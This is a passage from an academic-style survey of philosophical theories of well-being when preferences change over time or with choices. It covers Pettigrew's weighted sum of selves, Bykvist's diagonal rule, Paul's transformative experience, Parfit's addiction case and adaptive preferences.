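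On this theory, people can benefit from putting things off. Someone who wants to go for a run at any time today would do better to wait until the evening, only because they would then have wanted it for longer. Mariqueo-Russell finds this believable for an ambition like climbing Everest, which may become part of a person's identity over the years. Thirst is not a counterexample, because waiting for a drink also frustrates the desire to be free from discomfort. But the theory still implies that a runner with no such competing desire is better off waiting, which is hard to believe.

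The theory also treats a desire that triples in strength before it is fulfilled the same as one that falls to a third of its strength, provided that their average strengths and durations match. Many people think that fulfilling the growing desire does more good. Mariqueo-Russell replies that fulfilling the growing desire usually feels better, and that this fulfils a further desire, since people also want to feel satisfied. A more serious problem concerns people who have changed for good reasons. The theory implies that a woman who finds her vocation at sixty benefits less from pursuing it than someone who has wanted the same thing equally strongly since childhood, merely because her desire is new.

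Adjusting for stability does not settle whether lost desires count. Mariqueo-Russell leaves open whether a person must still have a desire to benefit from its fulfilment. If they must, the man at the party gains nothing from rock and roll, however long he wanted it. If they need not, the nearly fifty years he spent wanting it count strongly in favour of rock and roll.

### Counting every year, or the later years more

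Some philosophers think prudence requires attention to a person's whole life. *Prudence* (Bricker 1980) describes the prudent person as someone who has always acted so as to coordinate and satisfy her past, present and future desires as well as possible. The simplest way to apply this idea is to count every year equally, which avoids favouring any one date.

But the results are strange, because the right music for a party would depend on how long the guest of honour lives afterwards. Suppose Heathwood's man lives to eighty and prefers to the end that his fiftieth birthday party had easy listening. He then has thirty years in favour of easy listening and almost fifty in favour of rock and roll, so if the desires are equally strong, rock and roll was better for him. Had he lived to 110, easy listening would have been better. Similarly, whether giving away the estate is good for the nobleman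 depends on how many years he spends as a socialist and how many as a contented landowner.

Another option is to give more weight to later selves, because they have seen more of life. This favours the fifty-year-old's preference about the ride and the landowner's preference about the estate. In an idealised-preference account, however, the young nobleman's ideal self already knows what it is like to own land in middle age. If the earlier and later ideal selves have the same information, greater experience is no reason to give the later one more weight.

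Pettigrew argues that we can ignore our past beliefs when we decide what to do, because our present beliefs already take account of the evidence behind them. He adds that we cannot assume our present values take account of our past ones, unless all of them were estimates of some independent truth about value. Someone who trusts later selves because they know better about value is therefore relying on the evidential reading of idealised preferences.

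A person's latest preferences can also seem unreliable when death is near. Pettigrew discusses a case that Brandt attributed to Parfit and James Griffin. Bill has been a proud atheist all his life, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brandt thought that past desires should not count, and suggested that we could also ignore Bill's present desire because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew objects that Bill would then have no values left to decide by. This does not follow, because an idealiser can replace Bill's present preference with the one he would have on his deathbed if he were thinking calmly.

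Pettigrew similarly thinks that Bill still has his old values and that terror tempts him to act against them. Brenda, another atheist, converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* at the Vatican and is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. Her dying wish for a priest expresses values she really holds, so most of us would think it fine to call one. We can explain both cases without giving any weight to past preferences.

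### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Instead of choosing one self as the judge, Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times, and asks how she should choose on the group's behalf. Each self assigns each outcome a utility, a number that represents how much that self values it. She takes a weighted average of these utilities and chooses the option with the highest expected value:

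$$V(a)=\sum_{s}P_a(s)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(a,w_s)$$

Here *a* is an option and *s* is a possible state, which includes how the world is, $w_s$, and what the person values at each time. $P_a(s)$ is the probability she now gives to *s*, supposing she takes *a*. $U_{s,i}$ is her utility function at time *i* in *s*, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the weight of her self at that time. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 in each state.

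If nothing is uncertain, we only need to multiply each self's utility by its weight and add up the results. Suppose the nobleman is deciding whether to sign the document. His past self is a schoolboy with mild sympathy for the peasants, his present self is the socialist, and his future self is the landowner.

| | Give the land away | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolboy (past) | 6 | 4 |
| Socialist (present) | 10 | 0 |
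| Landowner (future) | 1 | 9 |
| Total with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Total with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

If the socialist has a weight of 0.5, the nobleman should give the land away, since the weighted total for doing so is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.5. If the landowner has a weight of 0.7, the nobleman should keep it.

The calculation also assumes that all three selves measure utility on the same scale. Pettigrew compares combining utilities from different scales to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. Suppose we have underestimated the landowner's feelings and should triple both of his utilities. Then keeping the land scores 8.9 and giving it away scores 7.1, even with the weights that favoured giving it away before.

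Another difficulty arises when selves differ in both beliefs and values. Pettigrew illustrates it with two people, Maura and Noni, who are thinking of seeing a film called *Washington*. Maura would enjoy it only if it is a biography of the president, and Noni only if it is a political drama. Each assigns a utility of 3 to the kind of film she would enjoy and -5 to the kind she would hate, and each is 75 per cent confident that she would enjoy this one. Seeing it therefore has an expected utility of 1 for each of them, compared with 0 for staying at home. But if we average their utilities for each kind of film, we get -1 in both cases, so they should stay at home. Earlier and later selves can disagree in the same way. Pettigrew's solution is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves ever cares about, and to average only at that level.

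### Where the weights could come from

Pettigrew finds that rationality places few requirements on the weights. Most of the considerations he offers draw on Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness, the links of memory, intention and character between different parts of a life. These links can be stronger or weaker, and Parfit thinks they matter more than the fact of being the same person. If Parfit is right, it makes sense to give more weight to the selves one is more closely connected to. Pettigrew considers connections through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, and sacrifices by one self that benefit another.

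Pettigrew gives weight to past preferences mainly because of the sacrifices past selves made. Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with her friends to practise and studying hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago her values changed, and now she wants to study particle physics. She receives a university offer that she would not have got without studying hard, on the same day that friends invite her to join a band. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the wishes of the selves who did the work, just as a student may go to university partly because her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal for her education, wanted her to go.

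The comparison is imperfect because the grandmother never abandoned her wish, while Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew answers that if we think of Blandine as a series of selves, her earlier selves never changed their minds either, because they still held their values when they ceased to exist.

Even if we accept this, gratitude can be a reason to do something that makes one's own life worse. Blandine might owe her past selves a year in the band even though physics would be better for her. Pettigrew is explaining how to choose, and he says the constraints he finds on the weights are closer to moral than to rational ones. An outsider can't use weights that reflect debts to work out which option would benefit Blandine.

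Weighting selves by shared values raises a different problem. The young socialist and the later landowner have little in common, so each gives the other little weight. The socialist would choose roughly the weights in the table that favour giving the land away, and the landowner would choose roughly those that favour keeping it. So if closeness to the present self determines the weights, the nobleman's good again depends on when we ask. Equal weights would avoid this, but Pettigrew objects that they could alienate a person from her own decisions, since she might have to act on values she rejects.

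### Would better information end the disagreement?

*Against utilitarianism* lists one reply to Sobel, which is that a fully informed person would have the same preferences at every period of her life. If that were true, we would not need to weight her preferences at different times. Heathwood is sceptical. He says that a fully informed person could coherently change what she wants for its own sake, and he calls ideal desires the "deus ex machina" of the literature because philosophers bring them in to solve every problem.

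Information removes some conflicts between a person's preferences at different times. Brandt's boy and Pettigrew's Erik both want to enjoy themselves and need only a better forecast of when they would. If the boy could vividly foresee how he would feel on a roller coaster at fifty, he would probably ask for a ride next week instead. Erik's pension scheme will send him to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't then, so a clear view of life at ninety should be enough to make him keep his money.

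The nobleman already predicts accurately that he will want the land later, which is why he signs the document. Knowing more about the pleasures of owning an estate might weaken his resolve, or it might strengthen it by showing him how comfort changes people. The landowner he becomes may remember perfectly well what he believed as a young man, and know as much as ever about how the peasants live. His younger and older selves differ in their fundamental preferences about how much justice matters compared with his own comfort, and they could do so even if they agreed on every fact. In Pettigrew's modern version of the choice, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities, knowing that once he retires he will want his children to have the money.

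The nobleman is then in the same position as Ines with her two jobs. If his ideal selves at the two ages still disagree about the peasants, his preferences alone do not determine which outcome is better for him. Somebody would have to choose the weights, and the young man and the landowner would choose differently.

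## Comparing options that change what the person prefers

The nobleman expects to lose his ideals whether or not he signs the document. In other cases, what a person will prefer depends on which option she takes. These option-dependent preferences make it hard to say which of two lives is better for her, because the standard she would use to compare them depends on which one she leads.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives two examples. In the first, a philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler, and he will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In the second, an unmarried man deciding whether to marry will come to prefer whichever option he rejects. If he marries, he will adopt exacting standards for marriage, find that his own falls short, and prefer to be single. If he stays single, his standards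 will be lower and he will prefer to be married.

The problem also affects theories that give preferences a smaller role. On an endorsement theory, a life is good for someone if it is objectively worthwhile and she endorses it. If marriage and single life are equally worthwhile, an endorsement theorist may want the man's preferences to break the tie, and then has to say which of his preferences count.

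### A grid of attitudes

Bykvist represents these cases with a grid. Each row gives the attitudes a person would have if she led a certain life, and each column gives the life she is judging. A positive number means that she favours the life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is indifferent. The philosopher's grid might look like this:

| | Attitude to Oxford | Attitude to Sweden |
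|---|---|---|
| If he lives in Oxford | 0 | -2 |
| If he lives in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

In Oxford, he would be indifferent to his own life and would dislike the thought of fiddling. In Sweden, he would like both lives but prefer fiddling.

Bykvist sets aside questions about time by assuming that the person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life and that the lives are equally long. The numbers measure her attitudes to each life as a whole. In an idealised-preference account, each row can record the attitudes of the ideal self she would have if she led that life.

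The grid contains two kinds of information, because favouring something differs from preferring it. Favouring something means having a positive attitude to it, such as being glad of it or wanting to bring it about, whereas preferring one thing to another only means ranking it higher. Bykvist dislikes headaches and is indifferent to not having one, so he prefers not having a headache without favouring it. If it were good for us to get whatever we prefer to its opposite, everyone without a headache would be enjoying a positive good. Bykvist therefore links what is good for a person to what she favours, and asks whether we can also link what is better for her to what she prefers.

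### A proof that the two links conflict

He states each link as a principle. According to World-Bound Well-Being, a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it if she led it. According to Dominance, one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. Dominance applies only to the apparently easy cases in which the preference stays the same, so it does not apply to the philosopher or the unmarried man, whose preferences reverse.

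Suppose Clara can stay in her village or move to the capital. If she stays, village life will leave her cold and she will dislike the idea of the capital. If she moves, the city will make her more enthusiastic about everything. She will like her life there and think of the village even more fondly. The numbers are those of Bykvist's Case 4:

| | Attitude to the village | Attitude to the capital |
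|---|---|---|
| If she stays in the village | 0 | -2 |
| If she moves to the capital | 8 | 6 |

The two principles then contradict each other:

1. If Clara stayed in the village, she would be indifferent to her life there (0). By World-Bound Well-Being, the village life is not good for her.
2. If she moved to the capital, she would favour her life there (6). By World-Bound Well-Being, the capital life is good for her.
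3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so the village life is not better for her.
4. She would prefer the village life if she stayed (0 is more than -2) and also if she moved (8 is more than 6). By Dominance, the village life is better for her.
5. The village life is therefore both better and not better for her.

The argument uses only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row. It doesn't depend on comparing how strongly Clara would feel in the village with how strongly she would feel in the capital, so denying that such comparisons make sense doesn't refute it.

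Some philosophers and economists would happily give up World-Bound Well-Being, because they think only comparisons between lives matter. But Dominance causes trouble without any help. Suppose a person can lead life A, B or C, and would rank them as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she leads A | C | A | B |
| If she leads B | A | B | C |
| If she leads C | B | C | A |

She would prefer A to B whether she led A or B, so by Dominance A is better for her than B. She would prefer B to C in both B and C, so B is better for her than C. And she would prefer C to A in both C and A, so C is better for her than A. Each of her rankings is consistent, but together they produce a circle in which no life is best.

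These are the rankings of Condorcet's voting paradox, with the person's possible selves as the voters. We could avoid the circle by requiring all three selves to agree before we call one life better than another. A would then not count as better than B, because the self who leads C prefers B to A. That wouldn't help with Clara, who has only two possible selves, both of whom prefer the village.

Another of Bykvist's examples, Case 5, shows more directly what comparisons leave out. A woman would detest both of two lives if she led the first, and love both if she led the second:

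| | Attitude to the first life | Attitude to the second life |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads the first | -20 | -20 |
| If she leads the second | 20 | 20 |

She would never prefer either life to the other. Someone who looks only at her preferences has to call the lives equally good for her, although she would hate living one and love living the other.

### Preferences that would not survive the choice

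Bykvist doubts that better information would bring the rows of the grid into agreement, because what a person would want with full information and no errors of reasoning still depends on her character, which the options may change drastically. The philosopher in Oxford and the fiddler could each know everything about the other's life and still not want to swap.

Information does help when a person wants something only if they will still want it when it happens, like the boy who wishes to ride a roller coaster at fifty. Bykvist imagines a bachelor who wants to be married only if he would still want it as a husband. Once he learns that he wouldn't, he sees no point in marrying. Bykvist suspects that many people now think of marriage this way.

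Preferences that express an ideal are different. Someone who believes that matrimony is sacred may want to be married even if he would come to regret it. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy. Telling him that his later self would be satisfied with dishonesty gives him no reason to drop this wish and might strengthen it.

We could guarantee that a person's ideal selves agree, whichever life she leads, by defining an ideal self as one who knows all the facts about value and wants only what is objectively desirable. But, as Bykvist points out, the ideal selves' desires then become an "idle wheel", because what is desirable already determines her good. This is the evidential reading of idealised preferences, with the ideal self as an infallible judge. The unmarried man would also still have no basis for choosing between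 the two lives if they are equally desirable, since his ideal self would be indifferent.

### Whose attitudes to use

If the rows still conflict, we need a rule for reaching a verdict from the whole grid. We could make every verdict relative to a row. The philosopher can say that Oxford is better relative to living in Oxford and Sweden is better relative to living in Sweden. These claims are consistent, but he already knew them, and he wanted to know which life would be better for him. Bykvist regards relativising as a last resort.

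Another option is to use the attitudes the person actually has. If this means their attitudes in whichever life they end up leading, Oxford is better for the philosopher if he goes to Oxford, and Sweden is better if he goes to Sweden. He cannot use this rule to decide, because he would have to know what he was going to do before he could work out what was best. The result is even odder for the unmarried man, because marriage is better for him if he stays single but not if he marries.

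A defender of the rule could say that an option is right if it would be best for the person once she had taken it. Both careers pass this test, so the philosopher can't use it to choose between them. Neither marrying nor staying single passes, so the unmarried man has no right option.

We could instead judge every life a person could lead by the attitudes she has in the life she actually leads. If the philosopher did go to Oxford, his attitudes there would determine how good the fiddler's life in Sweden would have been for him, however different he would have become. This loses much of the appeal of tying a person's good to her wants, which was that the standard would suit the person living the life. It also gives no standard for judging the life of a child whom a couple could have conceived but didn't, because that child has no actual attitudes.

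### Adding up columns and rows

We could add up each column instead of choosing one row, so that a life's score reflects how all the person's possible selves feel about it. But if we count every conceivable self, there will be infinitely many, and for each one who favours a life, another will disfavour it equally. So we would have to count only the selves she could really become.

Even then, the result can depend on lives other than the two being compared. In one of Bykvist's cases, a person would be indifferent to life A and favour life B with strength 20, whichever of the two she led. The column totals are 0 for A and 40 for B. If she could also lead a third life, C, in which she would favour A with strength 50 and B with strength 5, the totals would become 50 for A and 45 for B. A would then rank above B because of attitudes she would have only in C. Pettigrew's weighted sum is less vulnerable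 to this problem because it combines the selves a person has at different times within one life.

We could work along the rows, starting with a person's attitude to the life she leads and subtracting something for regret. Suppose she would rate each of two lives at 5 while leading it. In the first, she would rate the other life at 2, and in the second, she would rate the other at 10. If we subtract the gap between her rating of her own life and that of any alternative she ranks higher, the first life keeps its score of 5 and the second falls to 0. This seems attractive because she would like both lives equally, but would wish for the first while leading the second.

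The deduction can be too large, though. Take lives A and B again, and suppose that in B she would rate some other life at 100. Her regret is then 80, so B scores 20 minus 80, or -60. A scores -20, because in A she would regret missing B. Her favourite of the two lives, which she would enjoy a great deal, is then rated worse than the other and bad for her, merely because she can imagine a blissful life that perhaps nobody could give her. Bykvist also argues that the deduction is redundant, because the numbers already measure her attitude to her whole life, including any regret she feels in it.

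Bykvist considers a related rule that treats every unfulfilled favourable attitude as a harm. On this rule, a woman who leads the life she loves most would be worse off for each other life that she also likes but isn't leading. He replies that missing out on a good thing is not in itself bad for her.

### Bykvist's diagonal rule

Bykvist's own answer is to compare only the cells on the grid's diagonal, from top left to bottom right, which show the attitude the person would have to each life if she led it. On his view, one life is better for her than another if she would favour it more while leading it than she would favour the other while leading the other. If she would dislike both, the better life is the one she would dislike less while leading it.

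For the unmarried man, Bykvist's numbers are -2 for marriage and 0 for single life if he marries, and 8 for marriage and 6 for single life if he stays single. The rules then give these verdicts:

| Rule | Philosopher | Unmarried man | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | No verdict | No verdict | Village |
| Column totals | Equal, 6 each | Equal, 6 each | Village, 8 to 4 |
| Own life minus regret | Sweden, 8 to 0 | Single, 4 to -4 | Capital, 4 to 0 |
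| Diagonal | Sweden, 8 to 0 | Single, 6 to -2 | Capital, 6 to 0 |

The diagonal rule keeps World-Bound Well-Being and rejects Dominance, which removes the contradiction. Its verdicts do not depend on what the person goes on to do, and they cannot form a cycle, because each life has a single score. The drawback is that the rule counts Clara as better off in the capital even though she would prefer the village wherever she lived. Bykvist accepts this in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010), where he says that a life can be better for someone even if she would not rank it higher while leading it.

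His defence is that the attitudes off the diagonal belong to selves who don't have to live with the result. Clara will dislike the capital only if she stays in the village, so it is hard to see why the dislike should count against her life in the capital. In an earlier article, *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Bykvist applied the same idea to what a person ought to do for her own sake.

The rule does require us to compare the feelings of different possible selves. This is easy in the three cases above, because each person would favour one life while leading it and would dislike or be indifferent to the other. It gets harder if the philosopher would love both careers. Bykvist replies that we often make such comparisons between people, as when we say that a particular woman loves her husband more than a particular man loves his wife. He also suggests measuring how much a self favours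 a life by how strongly it prefers that life to something it is indifferent to. His opponents also need to compare the strength of preferences if they want to say anything about lives that the person's possible selves disagree about.

The diagonal rule has a more serious difficulty with ideals. It treats all of a person's attitudes as if they were conditional on their own persistence. If they were, each of her possible selves would judge a life by how she would feel while leading it, and every row would match the diagonal. But Bykvist wants to be honest even if he stops caring about honesty. Suppose he would rate his life at 10 while living honestly and at 12 while living dishonestly. By the diagonal rule, the dishonest life would be better for him.

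Bykvist can avoid this result because he applies the rule only to lives that are equally desirable by some objective standard, and he can say that the honest life is more desirable. Someone who thinks that preferences alone determine a person's good cannot say this. She could accept the result and add that people sometimes have reason to live up to an ideal even if doing so makes them somewhat worse off. That is believable for honesty, which matters to others, but less so for someone whose ideal concerns only her own life, such as a hermit who wants solitude even if she would grow to love company.

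### Loving a life after being rewired

The diagonal rule easily handles the woman who would detest both lives if she led the first and love both if she led the second. Her scores are -20 for the first life and 20 for the second, so the second is far better for her. Bykvist thinks this is obviously right, and it is if the second life brings out an ordinary enthusiasm that the first would have suppressed.

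But the same numbers also fit a different case. Vera detests her life, and a surgeon offers to rewire her brain so that she will love whatever life she has afterwards. She detests the thought of that life just as much. The diagonal rule still gives -20 for refusing the surgery and 20 for having it, so it counts the rewired life as much better for her than the life she has. It would do so even if her present attitude to the rewired life were -1,000 instead of -20, because that number is off the diagonal.

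Bykvist does not discuss rewiring, but he avoids having to accept the result by stipulating that the grid contains only "laundered" attitudes. Many desire theorists count only desires that are rational, self-regarding, autonomous and authentic, and he assumes that all others have already been removed. By "rational" he means only coherent, and Vera's new preferences could be coherent. Whether they count therefore depends on whether they are autonomous and authentic. The grid doesn't show this, so we need a separate test to distinguish her surgery from the ordinary ways people come to love a new life.

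Removing Vera's new attitude also removes the 20, the number the rule needs for how she would feel about the rewired life while leading it, so there is nothing to compare with -20. We could substitute the attitude she would have had without the surgery, but that is the attitude of a self who does not lead the rewired life, and the rule excludes such attitudes. A filter can therefore stop the rule from implying that the surgery is better for Vera, but the rule then cannot imply that she is better off without it.

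### Experiences a person cannot value in advance

To use the diagonal rule, a person also has to predict how she would feel about lives she has not led. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes cannot do this in the way they would want to. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book on transformative experience, she imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it. They say they love it and would never go back, but that you have to be a vampire to know what it is like. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, and your friends' enthusiasm is poor guidance because their preferences are now those of vampires.

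Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like when they could not have learned it otherwise. A personally transformative experience changes what they care about. Tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit, for the first time normally transforms someone only in the first way. Becoming a vampire would transform someone in both ways, and Paul thinks having a first child does too. Her other examples include a deaf man who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant.

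The argument about knowledge starts from the usual rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A person can apply this rule only if she has a value for each possible outcome. Paul thinks that in life's big personal choices, much of an outcome's value depends on what it would be like to live it, which a person judges by imagining herself in that outcome. If she has never had any experience of the kind, she can't imagine it properly, so she can't give it a value. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) applies this to staying childless by choice as well as to becoming a parent, and argues that neither choice is rational if it rests on projections of what having a child would be like.

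Paul's own solution is to choose by asking whether we want to discover what the new life would be like, whether or not it turns out well. This solution has found few supporters. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, thinks curiosity is a fine reason to try durian, but that it would sound frivolous to have a child or go to war to find out how it feels. Villiger (2024) notes in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, that the value of discovery does not help someone choose between two lives that are both new to her.

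### Using other people's reports

Most critics reject one of the argument's premises. Some deny that what an outcome is like to experience matters so much. Kauppinen argues that in life choices it counts for little next to things like being in a valuable relationship. Villiger defends Paul on this point, arguing that an experience whose value nobody can judge in advance might turn out good or bad enough to outweigh everything else.

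Others deny that a person has to imagine an experience to know its value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Transformative Experience*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa give the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't describe it. It is rational to look, because we can know that an experience will be good without knowing what it will be like.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how to put such evidence into the calculation. He has never eaten Vegemite, and considers a bet on a coin that wins him a slice of Vegemite toast if it lands heads and costs him £1 if it lands tails. He doesn't know how much he would value the toast, but he can treat this as one more uncertain fact about the world, like the fall of the coin. Suppose that other people's reports make him 70 per cent confident that he would value it at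 4 and 30 per cent confident that he would value it at -2, and that losing £1 is worth -1 to him. The expected value of the bet is then

$$0.5\times(0.7\times 4+0.3\times(-2))+0.5\times(-1)=0.6$$

This is more than the 0 he gets for not betting, so he should bet.

Paul objects that someone who decides based on statistics about strangers does not choose authentically, because she has not assessed the outcome from her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that he consults other people only to find out about himself. If he learned that the parents in a survey had completely different values from his in every other area of life, he would stop using their reports about parenthood, whereas someone who was merely deferring to the majority would keep using them.

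This answers the charge of deference well, but it depends heavily on choosing the right people to ask. The encyclopedia entry describes Sarah Moss's example of childbirth. If half of all mothers call it miraculous, a pregnant woman might conclude that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it so. But if she plans to decline an epidural, and only a tenth of mothers who decline one call it miraculous, that figure is wrong for her. Before a transformative experience, a person may not know which of her traits put her in an unusual group.

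Villiger reports a meta-analysis in which Mathony and Messerli (2022) found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. This is some evidence against Paul's claim that transformative experiences pose a special problem, though it does not show that people predict either kind well.

Reports help much less when preferences change. The vampires' friend may be able to predict with near certainty that she would love being a vampire, but she still has to decide whether that future love should count. Pettigrew doubts that higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, could settle such a question. Someone who now values friends above family may also want to be the kind of person who does. If he adopts a child, he will come to value family more and will probably be glad that he does, so his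 higher-order preferences will have changed along with the preferences they were supposed to help him evaluate.

### Could an ideal self know what it is like?

Paul's problem may remain even for an ideal self who knows every fact. Paul draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has read everything there is to read about colour. When she first sees a red fire engine, she learns what it is like to see red. If Paul is right about Mary, an ideal self who has only facts and descriptions may still not know what hearing or parenthood is like. Villiger counts Sobel and Rosati among the philosophers who anticipated Paul on this point. Sobel wrote of "revelatory experiences" that show people the importance of facts they already knew.

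We could let the ideal self have the experience, but that may change how it judges the options, as in Sobel's example of the first kisses. If the ideal self has raised a child and prefers parenthood, that preference will probably be a result of having raised the child, and an ideal self who had stayed childless might disagree.

Bykvist's reply to Paul suggests a way round this. He argues that to know being a vampire would have value for you, you need only know that you would like it because of how it feels, even if you don't know what it is like. An ideal self could know this about your psychology without ever having been a vampire. It could fill in every number on the diagonal in the same way and remain recognisably you.

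However, an ideal self of this kind plays a smaller role than idealisers usually expect. Sobel defended idealising on the ground that people's wants should be for things as they really are, but an ideal self that knows only how much you would like something does not know what it is like. Its own preferences also would not affect the verdict, because the attitudes of the selves who lead each life would already settle the comparison. If its preferences did count, they could still conflict with the diagonal. For example, the deaf man's ideal self might know exactly how much he would enjoy hearing and how little he would miss his old life, and still want him to stay in the Deaf community.

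## Deciding whether creating or adapting preferences makes a person better off

Ana's treatment and Vera's surgery both create preferences to fit a life already available to them. People also do this to themselves, often without noticing, when they stop wanting what they can't have. Someone who thinks satisfying a person's preferences is good for them has to decide whether satisfying these preferences also benefits the person. That question is separate from whether the method of changing the preferences is legitimate.

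Once a person has a preference, satisfying it usually does her good, wherever it came from. If Vera's surgeon has already given her a passion for gardening, a garden would make a good present. It doesn't follow that the passion and the garden together leave her better off than she would have been with neither.

### A craving you can always satisfy

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is not painful in itself but becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you all the supplies you need. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day goes on as before. You would prefer not to be an addict and will always mildly regret becoming one, because you dislike the idea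 and find it a nuisance to carry the drug around.

Parfit calls a theory Summative if it adds the strengths of all a person's fulfilled desires and subtracts the strengths of all the unfulfilled ones. Suppose the craving has a strength of 10, your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2, and we count both once a day. If Parfit leaves you alone, you score 2 a day, because your wish is fulfilled. If he injects you, you score 10 - 2 = 8. Over 10,000 mornings, or about 27 years, you score 80,000 instead of 20,000. The theory therefore implies that Parfit has made you much better off by injecting you, which is hard to believe.

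We can't solve the problem by ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have. Someone in severe pain intensely wants the pain to stop, and would also prefer not to have this desire, since without it she would not be in pain. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say the pain was not bad for her.

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You took the daily cravings into account when you formed your preference about being an addict, so he thinks we should not count them again. You would prefer a life without the drug whether or not he injected you, so the injection makes your life worse.

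### Do whole-life preferences settle the matter?

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”*, objects that it is unclear which preferences are global. This morning's injection is a part of the addict's life, and she can consider it as a whole. He also compares the addict to someone whose severe religious upbringing left her with an aversion to certain innocent pleasures that she regularly enjoys. Heathwood thinks it would be best for her to lose the aversion, but if she can't, she is still better off with the pleasures, even though she would prefer a life without them.

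In his second argument for global preferences, Parfit compares fifty years of great happiness and achievement with an endless life that is barely worth living, in which each day brings a few small pleasures. If the second life is long enough, its small satisfactions add up to more, but Parfit doesn't believe it is better. Heathwood replies with a sequence of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95 per cent as good in any given year. Each life seems better than the last. After sixty steps, a year is less than a twentieth as good as in the first life, yet if every step is an improvement, the final life must be better than the first. The reply is strong if we accept every step, but someone who is more confident in Parfit's original judgment can take that judgment as evidence that one of the steps is not an improvement.

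Even if Parfit is right, global preferences solve the problem only when they stay the same whatever happens. The addict always regrets the drug, but Ana's treatment changes her preference about her life as a whole, so afterwards she wants exactly the life she has. Her global preferences before and after treatment therefore conflict, just as her other preferences do.

### Wants that add nothing when satisfied

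We could instead deny that satisfying the craving does you any good. Bykvist denies that being free of a headache is a positive good for him, because he prefers it to having a headache but doesn't actually favour it. If it were a positive good, he could improve his life by creating new wants to be free of headaches, which he would satisfy just by feeling normal.

You may want the injection in the same way, disliking the thought of going without it but feeling no attraction to having it. Each injection then prevents something bad without adding anything good, and your wish not to be an addict is enough to make the drug bad for you overall.

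Alternatively, you might be strongly attracted to the injection itself. Heathwood doubts that you could fail to enjoy it if you know you are getting it and still want it while it is happening. Parfit's own theory of pleasure supports this, because on that theory an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If you enjoy the injection, it is much like a morning coffee that you crave and can always get, and few people would think a friend had harmed you by introducing you to coffee. Parfit's case is therefore a weaker objection to Summative theories than it first appears. We find it convincing largely because we picture a craving that brings only relief.

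A more radical view is that no created preference can do better than break even. Christoph Fehige, who calls this view antifrustrationism, asks whether we would do Kate a favour by painting a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her want it to be red. On his view, an unfulfilled desire is bad for a person, and fulfilling it only removes the harm, as paying off a debt brings the balance back to zero. The three ways of counting give these daily scores in Parfit's original case:

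| What counts | Left alone | Addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Every desire, fulfilled or not | 2 | 8 |
| Only the preference about the whole life | 2 | -2 |
| Only unfulfilled desires | 0 | -2 |

Antifrustrationism gives the verdict that Parfit wants, but it also implies that a woman who gets everything she wants from her work and friends is no better off than if she had never existed, and that a single disappointment would make her worse off than never existing. Fehige accepts these implications, but most people would find it easier to believe that Kate gained a little from her red tree.

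### The fox and the village

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or weakens because her options are limited. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asks whether the fox loses anything by not getting grapes he doesn't want. If we judge by his preferences, he doesn't. But he stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so it would be perverse to use his indifference to justify keeping them from him.

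In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy or felt angry about them, because they knew no other way to live. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. If we measured their good by how many of their desires were fulfilled, we would have to say that the programme harmed them until the water arrived. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, including the ability to be healthy and well nourished, whether or not people ask for them.

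The case for discounting a deprived person's adaptive preferences is strongest when someone cites them to show that she needs nothing more, and much weaker when she is asking for something. If a village woman wants a better stove, she will probably benefit from one, even if she would have asked for much more in a richer place. But if she doesn't ask for clean water, that is poor evidence that she wouldn't benefit from it, because her options are so narrow.

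### When it is good to want less

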